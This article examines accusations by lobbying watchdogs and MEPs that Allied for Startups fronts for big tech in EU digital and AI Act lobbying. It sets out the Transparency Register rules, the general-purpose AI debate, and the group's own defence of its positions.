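# The criticism of Allied for Startups as a big tech front in EU AI lobbying

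## Allied for Startups, its critics and the fight over general-purpose AI

Allied for Startups is a Brussels-based network of more than 40 startup associations that lobbies European Union (EU) institutions. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and three members of the European Parliament (MEPs) accuse it of presenting the interests of big tech (Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft) as those of startups. While the EU was writing its AI Act, the group opposed rules for general-purpose AI, AI that can serve many uses, such as a large language model. When legislators hear that a rule will hurt small firms, they need to know whether the objection comes from small firms.

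### The group, its members and its sponsors

Allied for Startups' *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* traces the group's origins to 2013, when its founder, Melissa Blaustein, was working in Paris and met four other people there who had attended a startup policy event in London. TechRound's *Global leaders join Allied Startups advisory board* gives the founding date as 2014, which may be when the group became an organisation. Tech.eu's *Represent! Allied For Startups launches first advocacy office in Brussels* reports that in July 2015 the group announced a Brussels office and hired Lenard Koschwitz, a former adviser to an MEP, as its director for European affairs. It joined the Transparency Register, the EU's database of lobbyists, that September. Membership has since grown from 14 associations to more than 40.

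The members of Allied for Startups are organisations, not individual startups. LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*, an older copy of the group's register entry, describes them as regional and national trade associations, charities and non-profit organisations that support startups and investors. One German association with 1,034 members lists the group among its memberships in the Bundestag's lobbying register (2025). A founder in Berlin may therefore be two steps removed from a position paper in Brussels, since the founder's company belongs to a national association that in turn belongs to the network.

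Allied for Startups' *Our team* lists an operational team of seven, including Serena Borbotti-Frison, who has led it as director-general since 2024. Several came from public administration, including a head of policy who had worked at Portugal's representation to the EU. None of the seven biographies mentions a job at a big tech company. Two of the people Blaustein met in 2013, Simon Schaefer and Michael McGeary, are now president and treasurer. The seven members of the group's Continental Council all come from startup associations, such as France Digitale, Startup Hungary and the Dutch Startup Association.

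Companies can take part without being members. The group's *Community* page lists "Members" separately from "Friends of AFS", "Partners" and "Affiliations". Delivery Hero, the food-delivery company, joined as a partner in June 2025, according to Allied for Startups' *The latest news*. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, found that all five big tech companies have been sponsors. The group told Schyns that sponsors have no vote. On paper, then, the associations govern and the companies contribute. The main dispute is over how far that division holds in practice.

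### The watchdogs

Corporate Europe Observatory accurately calls itself a "research and campaign group". For the 2023 report, Schyns used documents from freedom of information requests, interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and a count of the 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that MEPs had declared by mid-January 2023. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. Schyns also noted that these data were weak because most MEPs did not have to declare their meetings.

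Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the web page that launched the report, included an appeal to sign a petition. The two watchdogs had started the petition to open up the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law.

LobbyControl, based in Germany, works similarly. It analyses declared lobbying budgets, briefs newly elected MEPs and files complaints with the register, often with Corporate Europe Observatory. In September 2025 it protested outside the Commission's headquarters to call for a break-up of Google.

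Corporate Europe Observatory gets most of its money from private foundation grants. LobbyControl combines foundation money with donations and members' fees, and names the Schöpflin foundation as a supporter in its *Briefing Big Tech lobbying*. Both groups want stricter rules for the companies they investigate. The minutes and letters they obtain are still good evidence, since anyone can read them, but the groups interpret those documents as advocates.

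### What "front group" and "astroturfing" can mean

A front group claims to speak for one constituency while serving the interests of another that funds or directs it. Astroturfing means making a sponsor's campaign look like independent support from ordinary people or small firms.

LobbyControl lists Allied for Startups among "astroturfing associations", which it describes as bodies that pretend to represent small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) while taking big tech's money and arguing for its agenda. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* (2023) describes front groups similarly, as organisations that claim to represent SMEs, startups or developers, receive heavy funding from big tech and "often parrot its policy positions".

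Both descriptions are based on a group receiving money from companies and agreeing with their positions. Neither requires proof that a company directs the group, so people may read more into them than the evidence supports. It helps to distinguish three claims.

- **A company funds the group.** Accounts or a list of sponsors can settle this. The share of the budget counts for more than the bare fact, because a group can lose a small sponsor and carry on.
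- **A company directs the group.** Evidence would be a vote, a draft that the sponsor wrote, or a position that changed at the sponsor's request. Matching positions are weak evidence, since a company may choose to fund groups that already agree with it. On the other hand, a group that fears losing its income may follow a sponsor's wishes without any instruction.
- **Someone hides the link.** This turns on what the group told officials and the public, and on what the rules obliged it to tell them.

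A group that openly takes company money can still decide its own positions. But if disclosure rules require too little, a group can comply with all of them and still leave a legislator with the wrong idea of whom it represents.

### What the Transparency Register requires

The Parliament and the Commission created the register in 2011. The current rules, which brought in the Council, come from the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. No law forces a lobbyist to register, but access depends on it. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by officials of the three institutions, lists the activities closed to unregistered lobbyists. Commissioners, their cabinets and Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists. The Parliament requires registration for access passes,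 for speaking at events on its premises and, since 2025, for meetings with its managers. MEPs may meet anyone but must publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists.

Every registrant names its members, its affiliations and the EU laws it tries to influence, and declares any EU grants towards its running costs. The other financial information it must disclose depends on the kind of interest it declares.

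| Interest declared | Financial disclosure |
|---|---|
| The registrant's own, or the collective interests of its members (companies, trade associations) | Annual lobbying costs within a band, such as €100,000–199,999, and the cost of each lobbying firm it hires |
| Those of clients (consultancies, law firms) | Lobbying revenue from each client, within a band |
| Non-commercial (NGOs, foundations, research institutes) | Total budget, main types of funding, and the name and amount of any contributor above both €10,000 and 10% of the budget |

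A network of startup associations fits the first row. It must give a rough figure for its lobbying spending but doesn't have to disclose who funds it. A campaign organisation in the last row must name its large funders, so the register's rules on funding disclosure are stricter for watchdogs than for the trade bodies they monitor. The omission is odd because the preamble to the 2021 agreement lists sponsorship among the forms of influence that citizens should be able to follow.

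In 2024 the European Court of Auditors identified the underlying problem, which is that registrants choose their own category. An organisation funded by others can therefore avoid naming its funders by declaring that it represents only itself or its members. The auditors were mainly concerned with NGOs. Of the 3,529 registrants in the category for NGOs, platforms and networks, 1,207 had made that declaration. A trade association would naturally make the same declaration, and so would not have to name its funders either.

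Two other provisions might apply to sponsors. The code of conduct requires information that is complete and "not misleading", and registrants must list the entities with which they are "affiliated". It is unclear how broadly "affiliated" applies. According to BEUC's *The Transparency Register*, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in February 2024 in how the register's secretariat had handled a complaint about two food lobbies founded and managed by the same person. The Ombudsman recommended a clearer definition of affiliates.

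Anyone can file a complaint within a year of an alleged breach if they provide evidence that makes the breach reasonably probable. The three MEPs did so in October 2022 against eight companies and lobbying groups, including Allied for Startups, according to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*. If a complaint mainly concerns inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it within 20 working days, the secretariat closes the case and the registrant stays in the register. The heaviest penalty is removal with a ban of up to two years. Between 2019 and 2022 the secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year, mostly over data checks and missed updates, and the European Court of Auditors counted only six removals that followed a complaint and an investigation. The secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 registrants in 2022,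 so it could not check many entries closely. A group's continued presence in the register is therefore weak evidence that its entry is accurate, and a correction after a complaint does not by itself show that the group meant to deceive.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose AI

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring. Systems for high-risk uses, for instance in education, employment or law enforcement, would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they reached the market. Chatbots and similar systems would have transparency duties, and most other AI would have no binding duties.

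This design suits a product with a specific purpose, but it suits a large language model badly. For example, a small company might build a tool for screening job applicants on top of another company's model. Under the Act, this downstream firm is the tool's provider because it develops the tool and puts it on the market, while an employer that uses the tool is the deployer. Because the tool is high-risk, the provider is responsible for data quality and accuracy, even though it did not train the underlying model and may know little about how it was trained. The argument over general-purpose AI was about how much of this work the law should assign to the company that made the model.

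At first the Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns obtained. The term entered a Council compromise text in November 2021. In 2022 the French government, which then held the Council presidency, proposed requirements for providers of such systems. These were lighter than the requirements for high-risk systems, and providers would have assessed their own compliance. According to minutes from May 2022, some governments welcomed the move, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out altogether. That September Allied for Startups signed an industry letter urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals.

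The Council's common position of December 2022 postponed the question. Under it, the Commission would study the effects, consult, and adapt the rules later in an implementing act. Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half or more and read it as a win for big tech. It may have been, but governments had disagreed in May and could also have postponed the question because they still had no common answer.

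Her forecast that the final negotiations were highly unlikely to produce strict obligations did not hold up well. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on what it called foundation models. Opposition then grew among national governments, including France's. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* attributes a key part in that shift to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the AI startup Mistral.

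Parliament and Council nevertheless agreed in December 2023 to regulate the models directly. Under the AI Act as adopted, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that few startups come near.

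The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have two more years. Lobbying moved on to the code of practice, which guides providers on how to comply. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported that the two watchdogs accused big tech in 2025 of watering down the code too. The original timetable gave the Commission power to fine model providers from 2 August 2026.

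A few days before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for a set that covers uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. This is nearly the reverse of the order that the Council's 2022 text implied, because suppliers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, while downstream firms with high-risk products have at least another year before theirs begin.

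## The critics' case: big tech money behind a startup label

The charge against Allied for Startups grew out of the debate on two EU laws that came before the fight over general-purpose AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms on matters such as illegal content and advertising. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits what the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", may do to the businesses and customers that depend on them. Big tech stood to lose from both laws, and its critics say it paid others to object on its behalf.

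### The 2021 study of big tech's lobby network

In August 2021, while Parliament and Council were working on the two proposals, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a study for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, counted 612 companies, groups and associations lobbying the EU on digital policy. Together they declared spending more than €97 million a year on lobbying, almost a third of it by ten companies. The total had reached €151 million by 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

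Bank and colleagues called Allied for Startups and SME Connect "two good examples" of associations that ostensibly represent small firms but take big tech's money and lobby in line with its interests. SME Connect is a network that brings small firms and larger companies together with policymakers. Bank and colleagues listed Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Pinterest as funders of Allied for Startups. They took the names from the group's own website, so the sponsorship was public by then. Schyns's 2023 list also includes Microsoft. The lists don't give amounts, so they don't show whether the group could have managed without big tech's money.

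A startup network can give a company with its own Brussels office credibility that it couldn't get by hiring more lobbyists. According to Bank and colleagues, a standard argument in big tech's lobbying is that regulation would mainly hurt small firms and consumers. An internal Google paper on the DSA, leaked in October 2020, shows that the company planned to use this argument. Google wanted to "reset the political narrative" and spread the message that the DSA threatened benefits for consumers and businesses. MEPs would expect Google to argue this, and might take it more seriously from startups.

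The Google paper also mentions the group's work on the DSA, and Bank and colleagues call this mention "quite revealing". It shows that Google knew of the work and presumably found it useful. But Bank and colleagues don't quote the passage, and a company may well list a friendly association's work in a strategy paper without having ordered it.

In May 2021 the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, held an online round table on what the DMA would mean for small firms, with Apple as its partner. The speakers included an MEP, Allied for Startups, and ACT, the App Association. The meeting was closed, and the organisers turned Corporate Europe Observatory away. The event is probably the best illustration of what worries the critics, because a legislator heard two associations speak up for small firms while both took money from Apple.

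The group also ran a joint project on the DSA with Oxera, an economics consultancy that regularly works for Google. LobbyControl asked both organisations about their relationship with Google and sent reminders, but neither had replied when the study came out.

The group favoured self-regulation and moderate rules in the DSA, and argued on the DMA that startups need the big platforms to reach consumers and grow. Bank and colleagues found no hint of criticism of big tech in these positions, and that omission is the most telling part of their case. A startup association with no sponsors might well oppose heavy regulation, but one would expect it to comment on Apple's 30% charge on in-app purchases.

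Sponsored groups don't always agree with their sponsors. The same study records that the think tank Bruegel, which has links to many of the largest digital companies, still called for stricter merger control. The sponsor list alone is therefore not enough to make the critics' case, and they also need evidence from the group's positions.

### The 2022 letter and the complaints

On 28 June 2022 the *Guardian* published *I Saw Firsthand How US Tech Giants Seduced the EU* by Georg Riekeles, a former EU official and a director at the European Policy Centre. In a Medium post that summer, he wrote that during the debate on the two laws "front groups and other forms of hidden lobbying were swarming", on a scale that Brussels had perhaps never seen. Lomas (2022) quotes the post in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, a TechCrunch article, and notes that the European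 Policy Centre has tech giants among its members. Riekeles's account is good evidence that an insider found the lobbying extraordinary, but the passages Lomas quotes name no front group, so they don't show whether Allied for Startups was one.

In July 2022 three social democrats in the European Parliament, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, wrote to its president, Roberta Metsola. According to Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament*, they alleged that big tech had financed several campaigns that neither revealed their funding nor joined the Transparency Register. They described "shell organizations" that posed as representatives of small firms while serving their funders, and called for an investigation. Schyns reports that suspicion of Allied for Startups, SME Connect and similar organisations prompted the letter. But the allegation about unregistered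 campaigns doesn't fit Allied for Startups, which had been in the register for almost seven years.

The October complaints went to the register and had specific targets:

- three companies: Google, Meta and Amazon
- two large industry associations: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and IAB Europe, which represents online advertisers
- three organisations that claim to speak for small firms: Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council.

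Press reports count the complaints differently. Techzine, following Politico, reports complaints against eight companies and lobbying groups. Lomas counts nine complaints, two of them against Google, and presents the three companies as the main accused. The numbers agree if each of the other seven targets faced one complaint. Apple, which also sponsored the group, was not a target.

The MEPs accused the small-business organisations of having "pretended to be the official representatives of SMEs" while defending big tech's interests and keeping quiet about the connection. Techzine's summary mentions instructions as well as funding. If companies did instruct the group, they were directing it, which is much more serious than sponsoring it. Neither Techzine nor Lomas reports a document or a witness to support the claim about instructions.

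Registered companies have agreed to a code of conduct that forbids them to obstruct the register, and Tang argued to Lomas that a company does obstruct it when another organisation lobbies on its behalf. He gave the example of the Connected Commerce Council, whose entry didn't connect it to anyone. This legal theory is harder to apply to Allied for Startups, because its sponsors were on its website. Bank and colleagues also acknowledge that Google and Facebook had become more open about their ties to such associations, though only under public pressure. Still, an MEP who receives a position paper from a startup network is likely to look up the network rather than Google, and the register doesn't require a trade association to name its sponsors.

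The MEPs wanted the EU institutions to shut out the accused if the complaints succeeded. The group denied any breach. In February 2023 Schyns wrote that there had been no public follow-up, and no ruling seems to have become public since. The two watchdogs would have had good reason to publicise a finding against the group, yet their later briefing for MEPs doesn't mention one. Cases can also end without publicity, and the Connected Commerce Council told Lomas that the register had closed an earlier inquiry into its entry in June 2022 without a sanction. The complaints show that three well-placed MEPs backed the accusation, but without a known outcome they don't establish whether it is true.

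### The AI Act and the BSA statement

Schyns extended the charge to lobbying on the AI Act in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. Her data on lobby meetings, gathered with help from the data project Parltrack on 16 January 2023, cover 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations had 56% of the 1,012 declared meetings, while academics, researchers and civil society had about a quarter.

Nothing in the figures suggests that Allied for Startups was one of big tech's main channels into the Parliament. The group is not among the ten most frequent visitors, the last four of which had nine meetings each. The count may miss some of its contacts, since assistants, like most MEPs, did not have to declare meetings. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists often prefer to meet assistants, who do the drafting.

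Her argument about the group rests on the burden for downstream firms, many of them small. Large American companies and their affiliates made most general-purpose AI at the time, and they would escape that burden if the Act covered only high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft pressed for the models to stay out of the Act, or at least out of its high-risk rules, and the group signed a statement supporting the same position.

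BSA, a software industry association also known as the Software Alliance, announced that statement on 27 September 2022 on behalf of ten associations (BSA, 2022). According to Schyns, BSA was created in 1988 by Microsoft, one of Allied for Startups' sponsors, and critics have accused it before of recruiting small firms to back Microsoft's causes. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, reported that big tech had also asked some firms in his network to sign the statement, and that his alliance had advised them against it.

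BSA's announcement doesn't name the ten associations, which appear in a separate document. Schyns names Allied for Startups as a signatory and quotes a reply in which the group defends its position without disputing that it signed. She found the signature surprising for a startup network and pointed to the group's sponsors.

The positions that Schyns and BSA record are certainly close.

| Date | Who | Position on general-purpose AI |
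|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Google, at a public conference | The models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems; the firms that adapt them for high-risk tasks should |
| July 2022 | Google, in a paper for the Commission | The systems "are not themselves high-risk", and several requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" |
| September 2022 | US government, in a paper for the Council presidency | Risk-management duties for all providers would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible |
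| September 2022 | BSA's joint statement, which the group signed | The EU should reject the proposals, which would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI |
| Autumn 2022 | Microsoft, in an open letter to the Council presidency | The Act has "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI |

Schyns cites unnamed "observers" for the claim that the group's views match big tech's. On the AI Act, anyone can see the resemblance, but it is harder to say what it proves. A joint letter will naturally resemble the views of the organisation that led it, and signing one is routine. When the MEPs' complaints drew attention to joint statements in 2022, CCIA told Lomas that Brussels associations regularly receive requests to co-sign them. Schyns also found similar views among others whom nobody accuses of being a front. Some governments opposed covering general-purpose AI, and Renew,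 the liberal group in the Parliament, wanted the original providers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Allied for Startups takes up about one page of a report that runs to more than 30 pages. Most of the rest covers lobbying that companies did in their own names, which Schyns documents with minutes, emails and position papers. Her evidence on Allied for Startups is a list of sponsors, a signature and a matching position. She quotes no documents sent between the group and a sponsor.

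She also discusses the group in a chapter on covert lobbying, although it signed a public statement and its sponsors were known. Only discussions between the group and its sponsors before the statement could have been covert, and no public document records any.

### From the MEPs' briefing to the Digital Fairness Act

In July 2023 the two watchdogs filed a complaint against ACT, the other association at the Apple round table. In Corporate Europe Observatory's press release (2023), Verena Leyendecker of LobbyControl objected that big tech front groups can deal with the EU institutions "without having to disclose their funding". She called for trade associations to be required to disclose it.

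LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory then took their warning to new MEPs in *Is Big Tech Lobbying You?*, a briefing for the start of a parliamentary term, apparently the one that began in 2024. It lists four "astroturfing associations" and the companies behind them, linking ACT to Apple and Amazon, and the European Cloud Alliance to Microsoft. For Allied for Startups and SME Connect, the entry is "US Big Tech in general". The broad label fits a group with several sponsors, none of which is known to dominate. It also makes the charge harder to test, because it names no single company whose wishes could be compared with the group's positions. The briefing contains no new evidence about the group and refers readers to the watchdogs' earlier research.

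In a post that LobbyControl shared on 10 October 2025, the watchdogs said that Allied for Startups had been under-reporting its lobbying budget "for years" and that the register had forced it to correct its entry after they complained.

The post gives neither the old figure nor the new one, so the size of the error is unclear. An older LobbyFacts entry makes under-reporting plausible. For 2020, the group declared lobbying costs of €100,000–199,999 and the equivalent of three full-time lobbyists. That is roughly €33,000 to €67,000 per lobbyist, which would also have to cover any spending on offices, travel and events.

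The correction is awkward for a group that said in 2022 that it complied fully with the rules. But it concerns how much the group spent on lobbying, not who paid for it. Such errors are also common. The same watchdogs complained about 28 companies and lobbying organisations, and according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*, the register made 17 of them correct their figures and removed seven. Nestlé is believed to have under-reported its spending by €850,000 a year. A wrong budget is a reason to distrust a group's paperwork, but it doesn't show that the group is a front, because ordinary companies misreport their spending too.

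The latest accusation concerns the Digital Fairness Act, a proposed law that would target features of social media considered addictive. In February 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory alleged in *Addicted to the algorithm* that tech companies and industry associations had lobbied to weaken or stop the law. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists Allied for Startups among the accused, along with Spotify, Snap, TikTok and the employers' federation BusinessEurope, so being listed doesn't imply that an organisation is a front. Allied for Startups (2026) rejected the claim and pointed to its public submission to the Commission, which supported consumer protection.

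## The group's case: positions set by startup associations

Allied for Startups' main defence is that startup associations set its priorities and sponsors have no vote. It says it opposed rules for general-purpose AI because many startups would have had to follow them. By this account, big tech companies help fund a programme that others have chosen, presumably because they agree with it.

### How the group says it decides

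The group gave its fullest public defence in October 2022, after the three MEPs had complained to the Transparency Register. In a statement to TechCrunch, published in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, Inés Moreno-Alonso described the group as a "member supported organisation" of more than 40 independent, non-profit startup associations. She said that, under its bylaws, all of them vote each year on a mandate that defines the group's policy priorities. She added that the group had been in the register since 2015 and fully complied with the lobbying rules, but she didn't mention sponsors.

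A few months later, the group told Schyns that its sponsors have no voting rights and that "all our positions are formed in consultation with our startup association members". Together, the two replies describe a process in which members vote on the year's priorities and the staff then consult them on positions.

Voting on priorities isn't unusual, since a small staff can't ask 40 associations to vote on every amendment. But it leaves many decisions to the staff. For example, a mandate to keep AI rules light wouldn't settle whether the group should sign BSA's statement of September 2022, and neither reply covers whether members approved that signature.

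Public documents support parts of this account. According to Allied for Startups' *Encouraging Collaboration, Fueling Innovation*, membership is for organisations that represent startups at a national level, which would rule out a company like Google. Individuals and smaller organisations can become "friends" without the commitments of membership. The page doesn't cover voting or sponsors' rights, and the group does not appear to publish its bylaws or sponsor terms, so the claim about votes is plausible but rests on the group's own statements. Companyweb's *Information about Allied For Startups*, an entry in a Belgian company database, lists notices about the articles of association in October 2022 and March 2025, so today's rules may differ from those Moreno-Alonso cited.

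Perhaps the best outside support for the group's case is that members stay. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that the German startup association, which has 1,034 members, still listed Allied for Startups among its seven memberships in August 2026, five years after the accusations became public. If the association thought the group was working for Google, it could have left and still had a European network, because it also belongs to the European Startup Network. However, it may value the contacts and events more than the position papers.

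### Early support for the AI Act

Allied for Startups was lobbying on AI before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, was testing a checklist for developers to assess whether their own systems were trustworthy. Allied for Startups sent feedback "after consulting with 46 member associations". This is some evidence that it consulted its members on AI before the watchdogs' 2021 study, but it doesn't show how many of the 46 replied or whether any disagreed.

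In its feedback, the group asked for a checklist that would lower the cost of building trustworthy AI. It argued that in many startups the founder also runs operations, compliance and human resources, and can't do much with a broad question about risks "to the environment or to animals". It asked the experts to make changes that a company with a legal department needs less: more specific questions, arranged by stage of product development, with a focus on problems peculiar to AI, such as biased data.

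Allied for Startups welcomed the AI Act within a day of the Commission proposing it in April 2021. Its *Designing Artificial Intelligence requirements that consider startups will allow for innovation* (2021) praised the plan for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. It also approved of the focus on high-risk uses, but warned that a heavy regulatory burden could put European startups at a disadvantage to competitors elsewhere.

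Allied for Startups' blog post *What do startups need from the Artificial Intelligence Act?*, from about early 2022, made more detailed demands. Certification can take six months to a year, which may be long enough to close a small company, so the group wanted a fast track of less than four weeks. It objected that data sets "free of errors and complete" are almost impossible to achieve. It also wanted regulators to look at what a system does rather than its sector, so that a startup would not count as high-risk just for working in healthcare or education. The post doesn't mention general-purpose AI, although the term had entered the Council's text a few months earlier.

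The group had therefore endorsed a law built around high-risk uses before governments proposed to go beyond them, and its later objections follow from that position. This consistency helps its case only a little, because few people disagreed with the risk-based approach, as Schyns notes, and big tech appealed to the same principle.

### The objections to general-purpose AI rules in 2023

After signing the BSA statement, the group set out its own position on general-purpose AI in 2023. It began rather mildly. Allied for Startups' *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*, an open letter to the Parliament before its vote that June, found that the Parliament's provisional text took more account of startups than the Commission's proposal had. Most of the letter is about other parts of the Act. The group wanted:

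- sandboxes that are free of charge, easy to enter and similar across the EU
- a presumption that a high-risk system which meets all the requirements on leaving a sandbox complies with the Act
- a well-funded AI governance body, with startups on any committee that advises it
- a role for startups in writing technical standards and guidelines.

On general-purpose AI, the letter warned against "overregulating" foundation models, since many startups rely on them to grow. This left room for some regulation, whereas the BSA statement had told the EU to reject the proposals altogether.

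By October the group's position had hardened. Allied for Startups' *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* argued that any regulation of general-purpose AI and foundation models would harm startups, and gave three reasons. The web version is titled *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups*, although it speaks only for the group "and its Members".

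The first reason was legal uncertainty. Under the Act, a system's risk classification depends on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no specific purpose until somebody builds a product on it. If the law also regulated the model itself, the group argued, startups could no longer tell from a system's purpose whether it was classed as risky. This is a good argument against applying the high-risk requirements to models, but a weaker one against the duties the Parliament had voted for, because a developer can document a model or summarise its training data without knowing what customers will do with it.

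The group also expected the duties to create barriers to entry. Startups that build general-purpose AI would have to comply with fewer resources than their larger rivals, and startups that only use it would suffer if the duties discouraged others from developing models. The group cited a December 2022 survey in which 45% of startups considered their AI system general-purpose. For a startup association, this is the strongest of the three reasons because it concerns startups' own interests. It builds on the group's earlier reply to Schyns that "many European startups are in the scope, too." Schyns thought that exempting the models would push the burden onto small firms.

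The last reason concerned copyright. The Parliament wanted providers of generative AI to publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The group called this unworkable and said it duplicated the EU's Copyright Directive. The charge of duplication is weak, because the directive governs when a developer may copy protected works, whereas the summary would show rightsholders whose works the developer had copied. It is fairer to ask whether a small company could produce such a summary at reasonable cost, which depends on how much detail the law demands.

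After Parliament and Council reached their deal in December 2023, Allied for Startups responded with *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023). It applauded the sandboxes and noted that startups could have seats in the advisory forum, through which outside interests advise on the Act. The group had requested both. It objected that the duties for general-purpose models would raise startups' costs and make it harder for them to create and use such models. Calling these duties "last-minute" is only partly fair. The negotiators settled the wording at the end, but Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models six months earlier, and the group had been arguing against such rules for more than a year.

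### The code of practice, the Digital Omnibus and copyright

Once the Act was in force, the group turned to how the EU would apply it. On 3 April 2025 it published Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, which called the draft code "a step in the right direction" but too complex and burdensome. The introduction mentions 12 other organisations, while the list of signatories has 14:

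- **Startup associations:** Danish Entrepreneurs and Startup Hungary.
- **AI and innovation associations:** AI Chamber CEE and the Slovak Alliance for Innovation Economy (SAPIE).
- **Digital, technology and industry associations:** Adigital and AMETIC (Spain), Anitec-Assinform (Italy), Bitkom (Germany), ITL (Estonia), NLdigital (Netherlands), the Confederation of Industry (Czech Republic), Technology Industries of Finland, Technology Ireland and the Digital Poland Association.

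Two national startup associations signed the statement themselves, so here the group's view clearly had support among the organisations it claims to speak for, though they were a small minority of the signatories. One of the requests, legal clarity for companies that modify and deploy models, has obvious value for small firms. A startup that adapts another company's model needs to know whether the change makes it a provider with its own duties.

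That June the group complained that policymakers too often write AI rules "with only the largest market actors in mind". Allied for Startups' *Powering Europe’s AI Ambition Through Startups* (2025), a submission to the Commission, backed the AI Factories, an EU programme that gives startups access to computing power and data. The large companies the group criticised in it were Europe's older industrial firms, which it said buy too few startups and learn too little from them.

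Allied for Startups comes closest to breaking with its sponsors in its work on the Digital Omnibus. In October 2025, before the Commission published its proposals, the group submitted *A simplified digital single market for innovation and growth* (2025). Much of the paper would please any technology company, such as the request to pause new digital laws until companies have adapted to the existing ones. But the group also welcomed the Data Act's aim of making it easier to move data between cloud services, so that customers don't get locked in to one supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all on Schyns's list of sponsors, are the largest cloud suppliers and have the most to lose from easier switching.

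In the submission, the group qualified that support by opposing a right for customers to end any contract at short notice, because many software startups finance their growth through multi-year contracts. An exception to that right could also benefit the big cloud suppliers, depending on how lawmakers drafted it.

The group also said that browsers and devices should not become "de facto gatekeepers" by automatically blocking the cookies that advertisers use to follow people across websites. It is harder to say whether this position helps or hurts big tech, because Apple and Google make the leading browsers, but Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. The group named no company in either case. Still, it raised problems of dependence on large platforms, which Bank and colleagues had not found in its positions on the DSA and the DMA.

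When the Digital and AI Omnibus proposals came out on 19 November 2025, Allied for Startups welcomed simpler data rules, a single channel for reporting incidents and more time for high-risk AI. It regretted that EU law still had no separate category for startups, and repeated its worries about browsers and cloud contracts. It initially approved of tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, but by March 2026, in *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals*, it was asking for "clear, fixed timelines". The final law set fixed dates. The group also wanted a clear legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in algorithms.

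France Digitale, a large national association, shared the group's general view of the AI proposals. It called them "generally beneficial to startups and scaleups in Europe" and welcomed simpler transparency duties and better access to sandboxes for SMEs.

The copyright argument of 2023 came up again in 2026, when the Parliament adopted a report on generative AI by 460 votes to 71. In *AFS' Remarks on the INI Report on Copyright and Generative AI*, Allied for Startups supported the report's acknowledgement that AI training falls under the Copyright Directive's exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It opposed requiring developers to license or pay for the works they train on, and opposed a presumption that a developer has used protected works if it does not fully meet its transparency duties.

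Allied for Startups' *Making Europe’s copyright framework work for innovation* (2026), submitted to the Commission that June, explains why the group thinks paying rightsholders would hurt small developers most. A representative data set contains works by thousands of rightsholders, and an early-stage company can't afford to negotiate with them all, while a large company could absorb the cost. This is a real difference, and compulsory payment might well protect the companies that are already ahead. But the largest developers would also save money if the EU rejected it.

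### Replies on the Digital Fairness Act and the lobbying budget

In February 2026 the group answered Corporate Europe Observatory's accusation that it had lobbied against the Digital Fairness Act. Google and Meta did not respond to the accusations, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

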